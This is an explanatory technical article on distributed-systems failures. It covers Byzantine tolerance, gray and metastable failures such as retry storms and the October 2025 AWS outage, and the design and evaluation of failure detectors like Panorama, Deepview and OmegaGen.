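Huang and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no production system had yet used Byzantine-tolerant replication, and that people gave overhead and complexity as the reasons. Blockchains, which are shared records maintained by many independent parties, have since made it common. A 2020 review on the blog muratbuffalo traces recent blockchain protocols such as LibraBFT back to Castro and Liskov's paper. Facebook commissioned LibraBFT for Libra, a currency that never launched, but the Aptos blockchain has run a descendant of the protocol since 2022. The Cosmos network has used a protocol of the same family since 2019. Since 2022, Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, has made a block final only when participants who hold two-thirds of the pledged money vote for it.

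A cloud company can assume that parts crash rather than give false answers mainly because it owns all its machines. Blockchain replicas belong to strangers who could profit from a false answer, so guarding against false answers is worth the extra machines and messages. The 2017 observation still describes the usual practice inside a company's own data centres. Even in blockchains, replicas may not fail independently when most participants run the same software.

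### Why it would not end gray failure

Huang and colleagues grant that, in principle, a protocol that tolerates any behaviour from a third of its replicas also tolerates gray failure. In practice, a slow replica can still delay the whole system. In Castro and Liskov's protocol, the backups use a timeout to detect and replace a primary that has stopped. A primary that sends each proposal just before the timeout expires can delay every request by almost that long without being replaced. The rest of the protocol doesn't catch the problem because the primary's answers are all correct.

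Clement and colleagues showed in 2009 that a single faulty client or server could make four leading Byzantine-tolerant protocols, including Castro and Liskov's, virtually unusable. The protocols still returned only correct results, but very few of them. The team then designed Aardvark, a protocol in which the backups measure how much work the primary completes and replace it if it falls short of recent levels. This lets the backups detect a slow primary, and measuring speed is also the remedy that works for fail-slow hardware. Aardvark's peak throughput was up to 40% lower than that of the fastest protocol they compared it with.

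Byzantine tolerance can also hide a faulty part, as the spare links in Azure's training clusters did. One of four replicas can keep returning wrong results unnoticed until a second one fails and the system can no longer guarantee correct results. This is easy to remedy because a reply that disagrees with the majority is direct evidence against the replica that sent it, but somebody has to collect these disagreements and act on them.

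Castro and Liskov's later version restarts replicas in turn from a trusted copy of the software, whether or not anyone suspects a fault. It can survive any number of faults over its lifetime, provided that no more than f replicas fail within a window that can be as short as a few minutes. Restarting removes an intruder or a corrupted file, but it doesn't repair a defective core. A replica with such a core is still faulty after each restart, and it uses up the one fault that the system can tolerate.

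## Why do some outages continue after their cause is gone?

Most of the failures described so far end when somebody repairs or bypasses the faulty part. In some outages, the service stays down even after this, because the fault has overloaded the system and the overload itself now creates more work. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this a metastable failure. Engineers already knew examples under names such as retry storm, death spiral and persistent congestion. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper on his blog but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control systems, health care and operations research know the same kind of problem well.

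The paper distinguishes three states. A stable system has a low enough load to recover by itself from a temporary overload. A vulnerable system can handle its normal load, but a large enough disturbance, called the trigger, can push it into the third state, metastable failure. In that state, the system stays overloaded and its goodput, the amount of useful work it completes, is very low. A feedback loop called the sustaining effect keeps it there after the trigger is gone.

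### A retry storm in numbers

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, extended this framework. (Their first author is not the Huang of the 2017 gray failure paper.) Their slides illustrate it with a system that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700:

1. Interference from another program cuts the system's capacity to 600 requests a second. Every second, 100 more requests join the queue.
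2. The wait grows until it exceeds the clients' timeout. Each client then sends its request again, and the load doubles to 1,400.
3. The interference ends and capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400. The queue keeps growing, and the system spends its time on requests whose senders have stopped waiting, so they send new ones.

If the clients wait one second, the retries begin about six seconds into the interference, because by then 600 requests are in the queue. From step 3 on, no part of the system is broken, and the customers still want only 700 requests a second, which the system could easily handle if it could start afresh.

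A system recovers unaided if it could carry its normal load even with the sustaining effect at its worst. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues write this limit as

C<sub>stable</sub> = C<sub>norm</sub> / (w<sub>L</sub> × w<sub>C</sub>),

where C<sub>norm</sub> is the normal capacity, w<sub>L</sub> the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the load, and w<sub>C</sub> the largest factor by which it can reduce the capacity. In the example, each request goes out at most twice and capacity recovers fully, so the limit is 1,000 / 2 = 500 requests a second. At 700 the system is vulnerable. A trigger must also be big enough to overload the system in the first place, which here means removing at least 300 requests a second of capacity, or adding as much load. The interference removed 400.

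The limit falls quickly as clients retry more often:

| Retries allowed per request | Largest possible load, as a multiple of normal | Safe load for a capacity of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 500 |
| 2 | 3 | 333 |
| 4 | 5 | 200 |
| Unlimited | No limit | None |

Above the safe load, whether an outage continues after its trigger ends depends on the trigger's size and length. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues tested this by temporarily taking processor time away from the primary replica of a MongoDB database with three replicas. Clients retried up to four times after a three-second timeout.

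| Processor time removed | Duration | Requests per second | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Never recovered |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that failed, clients' attempts rose to about 20,000 a second, three times the normal rate, while goodput fell by about 90% to 600 a second. The database was still in this state when the run ended, more than seven minutes after the primary got its processor time back. A difference of one second, or of two percentage points of processor time, separated a brief dip from a lasting outage, so an operator can't judge from a system's past recoveries how close it came to a lasting outage.

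### Why the loop counts as the root cause

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues treat the feedback loop as the root cause of the collapse in the example, because removing the trigger doesn't restore the service. An incident report would normally name the trigger, in this case the interference, as the cause. A rush of customers or a slow disk could have started the same loop. Some triggers are part of normal operation. Charapko (2024), a co-author of both papers, describes a database that stopped working because a program on every active client ran a resource-intensive transaction at the same moment once a day. He argues that designers cannot avoid triggers but can build systems that tolerate the common ones better.

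The loop that sustains an outage usually comes from a feature added for good reasons. Retries hide brief faults from users, and a cache, which keeps copies of popular data in fast memory, saves money. A database that can handle 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache answers 90% of them. If the cache is suddenly empty, all 3,000 requests reach the database, which is ten times what it can handle. The requests time out, and because the application caches only answers that arrive in time, the cache stays empty and the database stays overloaded.

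Huang, Magnusson and colleagues reproduced this kind of outage in a web application. At low load, the application recovered even after they wiped the whole cache, but at higher loads, losing a small part of the cache left it stuck for at least an hour. Raising the timeout from one second to two made the system more tolerant because slow answers could still reach the cache, but clients then took longer to detect requests that had really failed.

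Health checks can also form a loop. If a replica fails its check because it is overloaded, the load balancer moves its work to the healthy replicas, which may then fail too. *Dealing with Metastability*, a Saarland University lecture, calls this a "killer health check". The Azure storage cascade followed the same pattern, as each server the system removed left more work for the others.

At Twitter, the loop involved garbage collection, in which a program periodically searches its memory for data it no longer needs. During a test at peak load, requests began to queue. The queued requests took up memory, so garbage collection took longer, which slowed the requests and lengthened the queue further. Operators reduced the load to more than 20% below its pre-peak level, but the share of successful requests kept falling, and the service recovered only after a restart.

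Engineers who don't recognise the loop may strengthen it. After an outage at the music service Spotify, engineers logged more information about failed requests to understand the retries better. In the next incident, this logging added work to each retry and worsened the overload. In 2014, servers of Amazon's SimpleDB database overloaded a locking service with retries, then gave up and stopped serving data. Engineers blamed the poor recovery on the servers giving up and decided that the servers should keep retrying. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues warn that unlimited retries make the loop stronger. A year later, storage servers of another Amazon database, DynamoDB, caused a metastable failure by repeatedly requesting updated membership data. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* explains that DynamoDB spreads each table's partitions over many servers,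 so many machines can need this data at once.

### How common are they?

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports (more than 600, according to their slides) for signs of a sustaining effect. They list 21 metastable failures, with four each at AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and nine at other organisations ranging from IBM and Facebook to smaller companies and open-source projects. Their abstract gives 22, which seems to include the case at Twitter.

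About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration, or undetected bugs, and about 35% were load spikes. Nearly half of the failures had more than one trigger. Retries sustained more than half of all the failures. Of the 18 failures with a known duration, seven lasted between four and ten hours, and the median was about five and a half hours. The longest, at IBM, lasted more than three days.

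Only about one report in thirty described a metastable failure, but at least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade were metastable. The selection favours severe cases, because AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an event has a broad and significant impact on customers. The classification also involved judgement, since many reports lack detail and some of the 21 cases are marked only as plausible. One of them, a ten-minute failure of a Cassandra database, doesn't meet the paper's own definition of a metastable failure. It ended by itself as soon as the trigger was gone, because the cluster was using only 10% to 30% of its capacity. The survey shows that metastable failures occur at many companies and can last for hours, but not how often they occur.

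### What the remedies cost

Fixing the trigger prevents a repeat, but recovery requires breaking the loop. The most common method is load shedding, in which the system rejects some requests so that it can answer the rest. In the 1,000-request example, operators who want to be sure of recovery have to bring the customers' load below 500 requests a second, not just below 1,000. That means turning away more than 200 of the 700 requests, although the system handled all 700 before the trigger. Operators who do not know about the loop cannot work out this figure, and Huang, Magnusson and colleagues attribute long recoveries and drastic steps, such as restarting servers, to this lack of knowledge.

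A retry budget raises the safe load in advance by letting a client retry only a fixed share of its requests. With a budget of one retry for every ten requests, retries can add at most 10% to the load, so the safe load in the example rises from 500 to about 909, but some users see an error that a second attempt would have avoided. The limit has to hold across all layers of a system, because if each of three layers tries a request up to three times, one request at the top can become 27 at the bottom. A column in ACM Queue points out that HDFS depends on ZooKeeper, which depends on DNS, the directory that translates names into network addresses, and that each has its own timeouts and retries.

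A circuit breaker is a part of the client program that stops sending requests to a service after too many failures and tries again after a pause. It stops retries completely, but it also blocks requests that would have succeeded, which is a serious drawback if only one of many servers behind the service is failing.

An operator can avoid the loop by keeping enough spare capacity. In the example, this means leaving half the system idle. With a cache that answers 99% of requests, it would mean a database a hundred times as large as normal load requires. Few operators would pay for that, so they run in the vulnerable state on purpose. Adding machines automatically when load rises costs less, but the new machines may not be ready in time, and some services cannot grow this way because each machine holds its own data.

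### Finding the loop before it fails

Testing a real system for this weakness takes a lot of work because the result depends on so many settings. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of tools that narrows down what to test. An engineer writes a short description of the service, including its queue, timeouts and retries. In seconds, a mathematical model called a Markov chain calculates how the service is likely to move between states, where a state is the number of requests in the queue and the number waiting for a retry. A simulator then checks the risky settings in minutes, and an emulator on real cloud machines takes hours. Stress tests on the actual service come last.

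In one simulation, a server that can handle ten requests a second receives five. Clients wait five seconds for a reply and retry up to five times. The load rose to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returned to five. The service recovered when the queue had room for only 35 requests, but with room for 150 it did not recover in the remaining half hour.

The difference comes from the waiting time. The server needs about 15 seconds to clear a queue of 150 requests, so each client gives up long before its turn, and with five retries the load can reach 30 requests a second. A queue of 35 takes at most about 3.5 seconds, which is within the timeout, so the answers still arrive in time to be useful. By this reasoning, the dividing line is a queue of about 50 requests. The longer queue causes the lasting failure here, although it seems safer because it rejects fewer requests.

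The models leave out a lot. The Markov chain replaces individual timers with averages, and its predictions become less accurate as retries multiply. In the emulator, retries made up a 20% larger share of requests after the surge than in the simulator, for reasons Isaacs and colleagues were still investigating. They had simulated at most three dependent services, and they accept that operators will give the results little weight until a test on the real system confirms them.

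*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) defines metastability by comparing two copies of a system, one that starts normally and one that starts just after a shock. The system is metastable if their outputs never stop differing. This definition makes it possible to recognise the failure without specifying its cause.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for why these outages continue. It considers components that are each stable alone, meaning that each returns to a good state if its surroundings behave well. It gives every component a number that measures how far it is from that state, such as the excess work in a server's queue or a retrying client's excess of unanswered requests. A component's actions never raise its own number, but they can raise another component's number or keep it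 from falling. If a chain of such effects leads back to the component where it began, the system has what the paper calls a metastable fault.

In a retry storm, each component's attempt to recover keeps the other from recovering. The client resends requests, which lengthens the server's queue. The server works through the queue, but many of its answers are to old retries and don't shorten the client's list of unanswered requests.

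Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about the components, a metastable failure cannot happen without such a circle. Designers can look for one by checking components in pairs, without analysing the whole system. But a circle does not always lead to failure, because the outcome also depends on the order in which the system does its work. In their model, the storm ends if the server answers original requests before retries, or if clients wait longer after each failed attempt. They therefore consider load shedding a poor remedy for a scheduling problem. An operator may still have to shed load during an outage, because the server cannot answer original requests first unless it can tell them from retries.

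Another reported incident occurred at a large gaming platform, where a manager program had to keep a minimum number of servers active. After some servers crashed, the rest were overloaded and missed heartbeats, so the manager put them to sleep and woke others. Servers went to sleep immediately but took time to wake, so too few were active when the replacements started. The replacements then became overloaded and missed heartbeats too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered. The proposed remedy delays each sleep command until the replacements have had time to start.

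Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues use this case to argue that earlier definitions based on overload are too narrow. The case is weak evidence for that, because overload drives the cycle and the 2022 framework already covers loops that reduce a system's capacity. Their proof that the new manager recovers also relies on simplifications, such as the assumption that servers stop being overloaded the moment enough of them are active. The main difficulty with the theory is that someone has to include the right components in the model. In another incident they cite, an air conditioner failed and a server overheated. A thermal manager put the server to sleep, and a load balancer treated it as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. A designer who had left temperature out of the model would not have found this loop.

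### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 October 2025, a fault in AWS's Northern Virginia region started an outage that lasted 14 and a half hours. It took down Amazon's own services and those of other companies. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging service Signal failed for hours. According to AWS's summary, engineers repaired the original fault after two hours and 37 minutes, but the outage continued for about 12 more hours.

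The trigger was in DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. One program, the Planner, regularly drew up plans of which network addresses clients should use to reach DynamoDB. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied the plans to DNS independently of one another, so that one could fail without harm. The fault needed an unlucky sequence:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusual delays.
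2. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, and all of DynamoDB's addresses for the region disappeared with it. The system was left in an inconsistent state, and no Enactor could apply a new plan.

From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, no program could open a new connection to DynamoDB through its regional address. Engineers found the cause by 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. Clients recovered over the next 15 minutes as their stored copies of the empty address record expired.

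By then, the fault had spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. A manager program there holds a lease on every physical server, a time-limited record that it must keep renewing. It needs DynamoDB to renew them, so leases across the region gradually expired during the fault. EC2 could not start new virtual machines on servers without a lease, but machines already running were not affected. When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to renew all the leases at once. There were so many that the attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

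AWS calls this state "congestive collapse", and it fits the definition of a metastable failure because failed work kept producing more work after the trigger was gone. Engineers had no established recovery procedure for it. After trying several other measures, they limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the manager's machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

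| Pacific time | Problem | Role in the outage |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. to 2:25 a.m. | DynamoDB's addresses are missing | Trigger |
| 2:25 to 5:28 a.m. | The lease manager is overloaded by its own repeated attempts | Sustaining effect |
| 5:28 to 10:36 a.m. | New virtual machines wait for their network settings | Backlog |
| 5:30 to 9:36 a.m. | Health checks remove working parts of load balancers | Second feedback loop |
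| 10:36 a.m. to 1:50 p.m. | Limits on requests to EC2 remain in place | Cost of the remedy |

Only two of these five problems involved a feedback loop. The delay in network settings was mainly a backlog of work, which shrank once engineers reduced the load. However, the delay also made health checks fail falsely, which caused working load balancers to be removed. The request limits that had helped the lease manager recover kept some customers from starting machines until engineers gradually lifted them.

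AWS finished restoring clusters in Redshift, its data warehouse service, at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 25 hours after DNS was repaired. Redshift's automation had tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, but it could not start the replacements, which left whole clusters unavailable.

AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. For EC2, it is building tests of the lease manager's recovery and plans to limit incoming work based on queue length. The EC2 changes will matter more if a different trigger appears, because they address what happens when many leases expire together, whatever the reason.

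### Busy machines and no service

A metastable failure can look healthy to anyone who checks one component at a time, because the servers are running, sending heartbeats and processing requests as fast as they can. In the MongoDB experiment, a monitor that counted incoming requests would have recorded three times the normal traffic, while users received a tenth of the normal number of answers. If the observer relies on such measures, the component is in gray failure by the 2017 definition.

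The observer usually detects the problem at the level of the whole service. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues found several incidents in which automatic alarms started the response, and they believe that most, if not all, of the affected systems had such alarms. AWS's engineers also began work immediately in October 2025. The difficulty in these cases was deciding what to do after the alarm.

The two kinds of failure therefore need different remedies. A better observer ends a gray failure, but in a metastable failure there may be no faulty part to replace, and replacing a healthy one removes capacity when the system needs it most. Gray failure is not just another name for slow hardware, as Huang, Magnusson and colleagues list it, but they are right that a slow part can trigger a metastable failure. If the observer misses the slow part, the overload has more time to build up, and replacing the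 part may no longer restore service.

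## How can a system see a component as its users see it?

A better observer can end a gray failure, but more measurements don't help if nobody knows which values are bad. Before an AWS outage in October 2012, a monitor tracked memory use but raised no alarm as a leak built up, because engineers found it hard to set an accurate threshold for a system whose load kept changing. *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) cites this case and proposes taking evidence from the components that send requests to the faulty one. Its detector, Panorama, grew out of the 2017 work on gray failure.

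One example is a ZooKeeper leader that got stuck while holding a lock and, like the leader with the slow network card, blocked all writes. It still answered the built-in health query "RUOK" with "IMOK". Other components already had evidence of the fault. A Cassandra database that used ZooKeeper for locks was hitting timeouts while its own requests piled up, and followers that asked the leader for a copy of its data got errors.

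### Errors that callers handle but do not report

When a ZooKeeper follower copies data from the leader, it checks that a fixed signature follows the data. If the signature is wrong or the connection breaks, the follower writes a warning to its own log and closes the connection. Other programs retry, use an older copy of the answer, or exit. These reactions protect the caller without giving the observer any information.

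Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. Programmers try to minimize dependencies between components, so they leave each component to detect and repair its own faults. Even programmers who want to report an error usually have no common channel for it. The logs contain the evidence, but operators normally compare logs from different machines only after an incident has begun.

### How Panorama turns callers into observers

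Panorama analyses a program's code before it runs and adds the missing reports. Its components are processes and threads. The analysis has four steps:

1. It finds the calls that cross from one component to another, such as a network message or a call into another thread.
2. It identifies the component that makes each call (the observer) and the one that receives it (the subject). The same write instruction may go to a local disk or to another machine, so Panorama attaches the subject's identity to a network connection when the program opens it.
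3. It finds the places where the program reacts to a failed call or rejects a malformed reply, and inserts a report there. The report is more severe if the program reacts drastically, for example by exiting.
4. It inserts reports of successful calls too, and merges those that lie close together, because successes are frequent.

Panorama avoids blaming a component for an error that may have another cause. For example, if a program raises an error because the sum of two numbers is too large, and only one of them came from the other component, Panorama ignores the error.

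Engineers have to tell the tool which functions cross boundaries and which use queues. This required between 16 annotations for the database HBase and 65 for the file system HDFS. Annotating HDFS took one of the researchers a day and a half. The analysis took less than ten seconds per system.

Each report contains the time, the observer, the subject, the subject's apparent status and the context, which is what the observer was doing. A small Panorama process beside each monitored process stores the reports. It sends its first report about a new subject to all the other Panorama processes, and those whose components never interact with that subject decline further updates. Reports expire after a while so that old evidence doesn't distort the verdict.

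If Panorama relied only on the latest report, it would often judge a component that failed every second request to be healthy. If it treated any negative report as decisive, one faulty caller could cause it to judge a healthy component unhealthy. It therefore decides in two steps. For each context, it first reads each observer's recent reports, starting with the newest, and counts that observer's verdict as unhealthy if the latest report is negative or if successes are not in a clear majority. It then takes the majority of the observers' verdicts for that context.

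The separate contexts matter because many gray failures affect only some operations. If a stuck leader still answers reads and a client sends nine reads for every write, 90% of the client's requests succeed. The leader would be judged healthy in a vote on all requests together, but not in a vote on writes alone.

### The dead thread behind a queue

An early version of Panorama missed a real ZooKeeper failure, which developed as follows:

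1. An encryption module in Linux occasionally corrupted packets, and the system skipped the checksum that would have revealed this.
2. One corrupted packet reached the ZooKeeper leader with a wrong value for the length of a piece of text. The leader tried to reserve that much memory and ran out.
3. The error ended the thread that carries out the first step of processing every request. The rest of the program kept running and sent heartbeats, so the followers did not elect a new leader.

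Applications had many lock timeouts. The investigating engineer first found that each client had opened far more connections than usual, which looked like a fault in the client software.

Panorama had inserted a report at the right place, where another thread hands requests to the one that died. But the sending thread only adds each request to a queue and continues immediately. The queue rejects requests only when it is full, and its limit was 2,147,483,647. At 1,000 requests a second, it would take about 25 days to fill, if memory didn't run out first. Panorama therefore counted each queued request as evidence that the dead thread was healthy.

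Huang and colleagues then examined how components interact in several systems and found four patterns. They call a queue or other intermediate layer an indirection.

| Pattern | Can the caller detect that the other component has failed? | Can the other component detect that the caller has failed? |
|---|---|---|
| No indirection | Yes, from errors, timeouts and bad replies | To some extent, when it replies |
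| Indirection in the request | Poorly, because the queue accepts the request | Yes, if it replies directly |
| Indirection in the reply | Yes | Poorly |
| Indirection in both | Poorly | Poorly |

Programmers use queues so that two threads can work without waiting for each other. A Cassandra server that asks several replicas for data collects the replies in a queue until it has enough of them. Direct calls and queued requests are both widespread. ZooKeeper often uses direct calls, while Cassandra relies more on queues for requests. When there is a queue between the caller and the component, an error is still good evidence of a fault, but a success may only show that the queue works.

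Panorama treats such an interaction as having a beginning and an end. When a caller puts a request into a queue, Panorama records the status PENDING, which is weak evidence of health. If the answer arrives, a HEALTHY report completes the record, and if the caller gives up waiting, an UNHEALTHY report overrides the PENDING status. Panorama also counts a component as unhealthy if it has too many unfinished PENDING reports.

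The same method catches direct calls that never return. A caller stuck waiting never reaches the code that would report the problem, but its PENDING report from before the call is already in the store. If the analysis cannot find where an interaction ends, it leaves out the PENDING report too, because otherwise every such request would eventually look like a failure.

### How well it worked

The slides for Huang and colleagues' paper list the 15 production gray failures they reproduced to test Panorama. Five come from ZooKeeper (including the corrupted packet), four each from Cassandra and HDFS, and two from HBase. In every case the service was severely disrupted while the failing component appeared healthy.

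Panorama detected each of the 15 failures in less than seven seconds. The existing detectors found only one within five minutes, and that took 86 seconds. Panorama also pointed to the part that had failed. When a ZooKeeper leader got stuck, for example, the contexts of the negative reports led to the thread that writes out the leader's data. Panorama slowed the four systems by less than 3%, though the slowdown could reach 18% if it didn't merge and batch reports.

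The other detectors looked mainly for crashes, so the comparison is better evidence that crash detectors miss gray failures than that Panorama is the best alternative. The researchers also knew all 15 failures beforehand and had redesigned the tool after it missed one of them. Its perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how many new failures it would catch.

### Probes that imitate a user

Panorama depends on real traffic, so it has no evidence about a function that nobody is using. A probe tests such a function by sending an artificial request similar to a user's. In Microsoft's Pingmesh, which Guo and colleagues described in 2015, servers in a data-centre network regularly open connections to one another and record how long this takes. A connection that takes about three seconds usually means that the first packet was lost and the sender tried again, so the measurements reveal a switch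 that drops packets silently. Testing every pair of servers would take too many probes, so each server tests all the others in its rack but only some elsewhere.

In *Live Forensics for HPC Systems*, Jha, Cui and colleagues applied the method to storage on the Blue Waters supercomputer. Their probes read or write data as a real program would and can choose which disk or server handles the request. They need this choice because more than 28,000 computing nodes shared 17,280 disks, making over 480 million pairs, too many to test them all. If a probe succeeds, every part on its path is probably healthy. If it fails, at least one part is at fault, and other probes that cross some of the same parts narrow down which.

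Before the monitoring system Kaleidoscope was in use, a partial failure in one load balancer slowed applications by up to 25% and went undetected for several weeks. Kaleidoscope located 99.3% of 843 problems that operators had already identified and resolved, and it found some that they had missed. Its probes and other monitoring used less than 0.01% of the storage system's peak throughput.

Probes can take up a far larger share of a small service's capacity. If a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and 200 machines each probe it once a second, the probes use a fifth of its capacity. During an overload, they take capacity from users' requests and can set off a killer health check. A probe that requires less work reduces the load but is less like a user's request, and a ping is the extreme case.

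AWS's guidance on gray failures applies the user's view to a fault in one availability zone, a group of data centres that fails independently of the others in its region. It advises customers to measure errors and response times separately for each zone, using both real requests and probes. If one zone is clearly worse than the rest and the fault affects more than one of its servers, the customer moves traffic out of it and looks for the cause later. This resembles comparing slow disks with their peers, and it works even when AWS's own monitoring shows the zone as healthy. It requires spare capacity, because when a customer leaves one of three zones, the other two must each carry 50% more traffic. It doesn't help if the fault affects every zone equally.

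### Combining many weak reports

A cloud provider cannot add reporting code to its customers' programs, but its own hosts record some of the failures that customers experience. Deepview, which Zhang and colleagues built at Azure, uses the crashes that occur when a virtual machine cannot reach its remote disk. It groups the virtual machines by the compute cluster they run in and the storage cluster that holds their disks, then calculates what share of each group crashed within the last hour. In a grid with compute clusters as rows and storage clusters as columns, high crash rates along a row suggest a problem in that compute cluster, and high rates down a column suggest a problem in that storage cluster.

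The network between them needs a calculation. If n machines use the same path and e of them crash, then

1 − e/n ≈ p<sub>compute</sub> × p<sub>network</sub> × p<sub>storage</sub>,

where each p is the probability that the part in question is working properly. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so Deepview has one linear equation for each path. The equations often have more than one solution. With two compute clusters, two storage clusters and one network, there are four equations and five unknowns. If all four paths show the same crash rate, the fault could be in both compute clusters, in both storage clusters or in the network. Deepview prefers the explanation with the fewest faulty parts, here the network, because several independent faults rarely occur within an hour. It does this with Lasso, a form of regression that adds a penalty for each part it blames. A statistical test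 then checks whether a part's estimated failure rate is too far from the average to be chance.

This lets Deepview use faint signals. Engineers once brought a new storage cluster into service with a test feature switched on by mistake, which made some customers' disks unavailable. Crashes began at only about ten virtual machines an hour and never exceeded 28. Deepview estimated the chance of failure at 34% for the storage cluster and at 4.7% and 0.2% for two compute clusters, and its statistical test cleared both compute clusters. Azure's earlier method, a fixed threshold, would have detected the fault 22 hours later.

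| | Before Deepview | With Deepview |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect and locate an incident | Tens of minutes, sometimes hours | Under 10 minutes |
| Unexplained disk-related crashes per day | Several thousand, or tens of thousands | Fewer than 500 |

The paper gives one of the earlier crash figures in its introduction and the other in its abstract, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. In one month, Deepview found 100 patterns of failure. Seventy matched incidents that Azure's staff had already recorded, and the other 30 were real faults that the previous alarms had missed. In a test on 42 past incidents, Deepview identified every faulty part, and 90% of the parts it flagged were at fault. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the 90% figure may be too high, because they tested only periods in which an incident had occurred.

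Deepview also depends on crashes, and by default a machine crashes only after a disk request has gone unanswered for two minutes. A disk that took 90 seconds to answer each request would make the machine nearly useless without giving Deepview any evidence.

### Watchdogs made from the program's own code

Some parts of a program serve no caller directly. *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software* (Lou, Huang and Smith, 2020) examines 100 partial failures, in which a process loses some of its functions but keeps running. The failures come from the records of ZooKeeper, Cassandra, HDFS, the Apache web server and the cluster manager Mesos, with 20 from each. In 48 cases a function got stuck, and in 17 it became very slow. In 13, part of the program kept running in an undefined state, for example after a thread accidentally left its main loop.

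A particular environment, input or fault elsewhere triggered 71 of the 100 failures, and Lou and colleagues conclude that checks must run in production. Testing can still find such bugs. Wu, Pan and Huang (2024), in *Efficient Exposure of Partial Failure Bugs in Distributed Systems*, used a tool that injects faults at carefully chosen moments to find 20 new ones in six extensively tested systems.

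For production, Lou and colleagues built OmegaGen, which creates a watchdog, a small monitoring program, from the code of the program it will monitor:

1. It finds the loops that run for as long as the program does.
2. Within them, it selects operations that can fail because of their surroundings, such as writing to a disk, waiting for a lock or reserving memory. It leaves out pure calculation, such as sorting.
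3. It removes everything else and turns the selected operations into checks.
4. It adds code to the main program that passes current data to the checks, so that they run on realistic input.

The watchdog runs inside the process it monitors, so it suffers the same memory shortages and pauses. To avoid damaging the program's own files, it works on copies of the data and writes to a test file in the same directory as the real one. By default, it replaces network messages with a ping, so it could miss a faulty link that can carry only small messages.

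The watchdogs detected 20 of 22 reproduced failures, with a median detection time of 4.2 seconds. For 11 of those 20, they identified the exact instruction that had failed. One watchdog also exposed an unknown bug in the latest version of ZooKeeper, similar to one that developers had already fixed elsewhere in the code.

The study included a detector based on Panorama's method of collecting evidence from callers. It found only seven of the 22 failures, although Panorama had found all 15 in its own tests. The choice of failures explains much of the difference. Panorama's cases had visibly disrupted a service, while many of the study's affected internal tasks that callers do not notice at first. In one, HBase kept writing to the same log files instead of starting new ones, so the files grew enormous. Under the 2017 definition, this is a latent fault until it affects a user, so a gray failure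 detector would be right not to report it yet, but an operator would want to know before the disk fills up.

The methods also complement each other. The caller-based detector found one of the two failures that the watchdogs missed, and a script that checked logs and standard measurements found both. But the script raised too many false alarms to be a good detector by itself. On ZooKeeper, 3.2% to 9.6% of its checks were false alarms. The watchdogs reduced throughput by 5% to 6.6%, at least twice as much as Panorama did.

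### False alarms and unreliable observers

The watchdogs raised no false alarms in 12 hours of normal operation, but up to 1.2% of checks failed falsely when Lou and colleagues restarted machines, increased the load or injected harmless errors. Repeating a failed check before raising the alarm cut this to at most 0.07%, and to 0.01% for ZooKeeper. Satarin, who presented the study to a reading group on distributed systems, calculated that 0.01% still means about eight false alarms a day if a check runs every second. On a thousand machines that is more than 8,000 a day, too many for staff to investigate. This overestimates the number on an ordinary day, but operators most need reliable alarms under difficult conditions like those tested.

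Panorama ran for 25 hours beside a ZooKeeper cluster under normal load and produced 797,219 verdicts. All but 705 were healthy, and those 705 came in the first 22 seconds, while the cluster was starting up. This is a good result, but it covers one small cluster for about a day.

Faulty observers are a greater threat to Panorama. In one test, an overloaded follower kept reporting that the ZooKeeper leader was unhealthy, and the other observers outvoted it. When many followers were overloaded, Panorama wrongly reported the leader as unhealthy. Voting protects against observers that fail independently, but an overload affects many at once. If a reactor had acted on that verdict, it would have replaced a working leader during the overload.

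Deepview's grid suggests a partial remedy. A follower that reports trouble with every component it contacts is probably the faulty one, just as a full row of failures points to a faulty compute cluster. Panorama judges each subject separately and so doesn't use this evidence. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not trace cause and effect, although doing so would help it find the source of a spreading failure.

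### Whose reports to trust

Panorama's design assumes that the components it monitors trust one another and together serve untrusted outside applications. This is reasonable for one company's own programs, but it means that Panorama does not judge a component's health using reports from customers' programs, which count as users in the 2017 model.

Giving them one would create two problems. A customer could falsely report a shared server as broken to get it restarted, and a customer with many accounts could outvote everybody else. Reports also contain the operation the observer was performing, so sharing them between customers would reveal which services a competitor uses and when they fail. Deepview avoids both problems because it takes its evidence only from Azure's own hosts, but the crashes it relies on are a coarse signal. The measurements that AWS recommends stay with the customer who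 makes them, which protects the customer's privacy but gives AWS's observer no new information unless the customer reports the problem.

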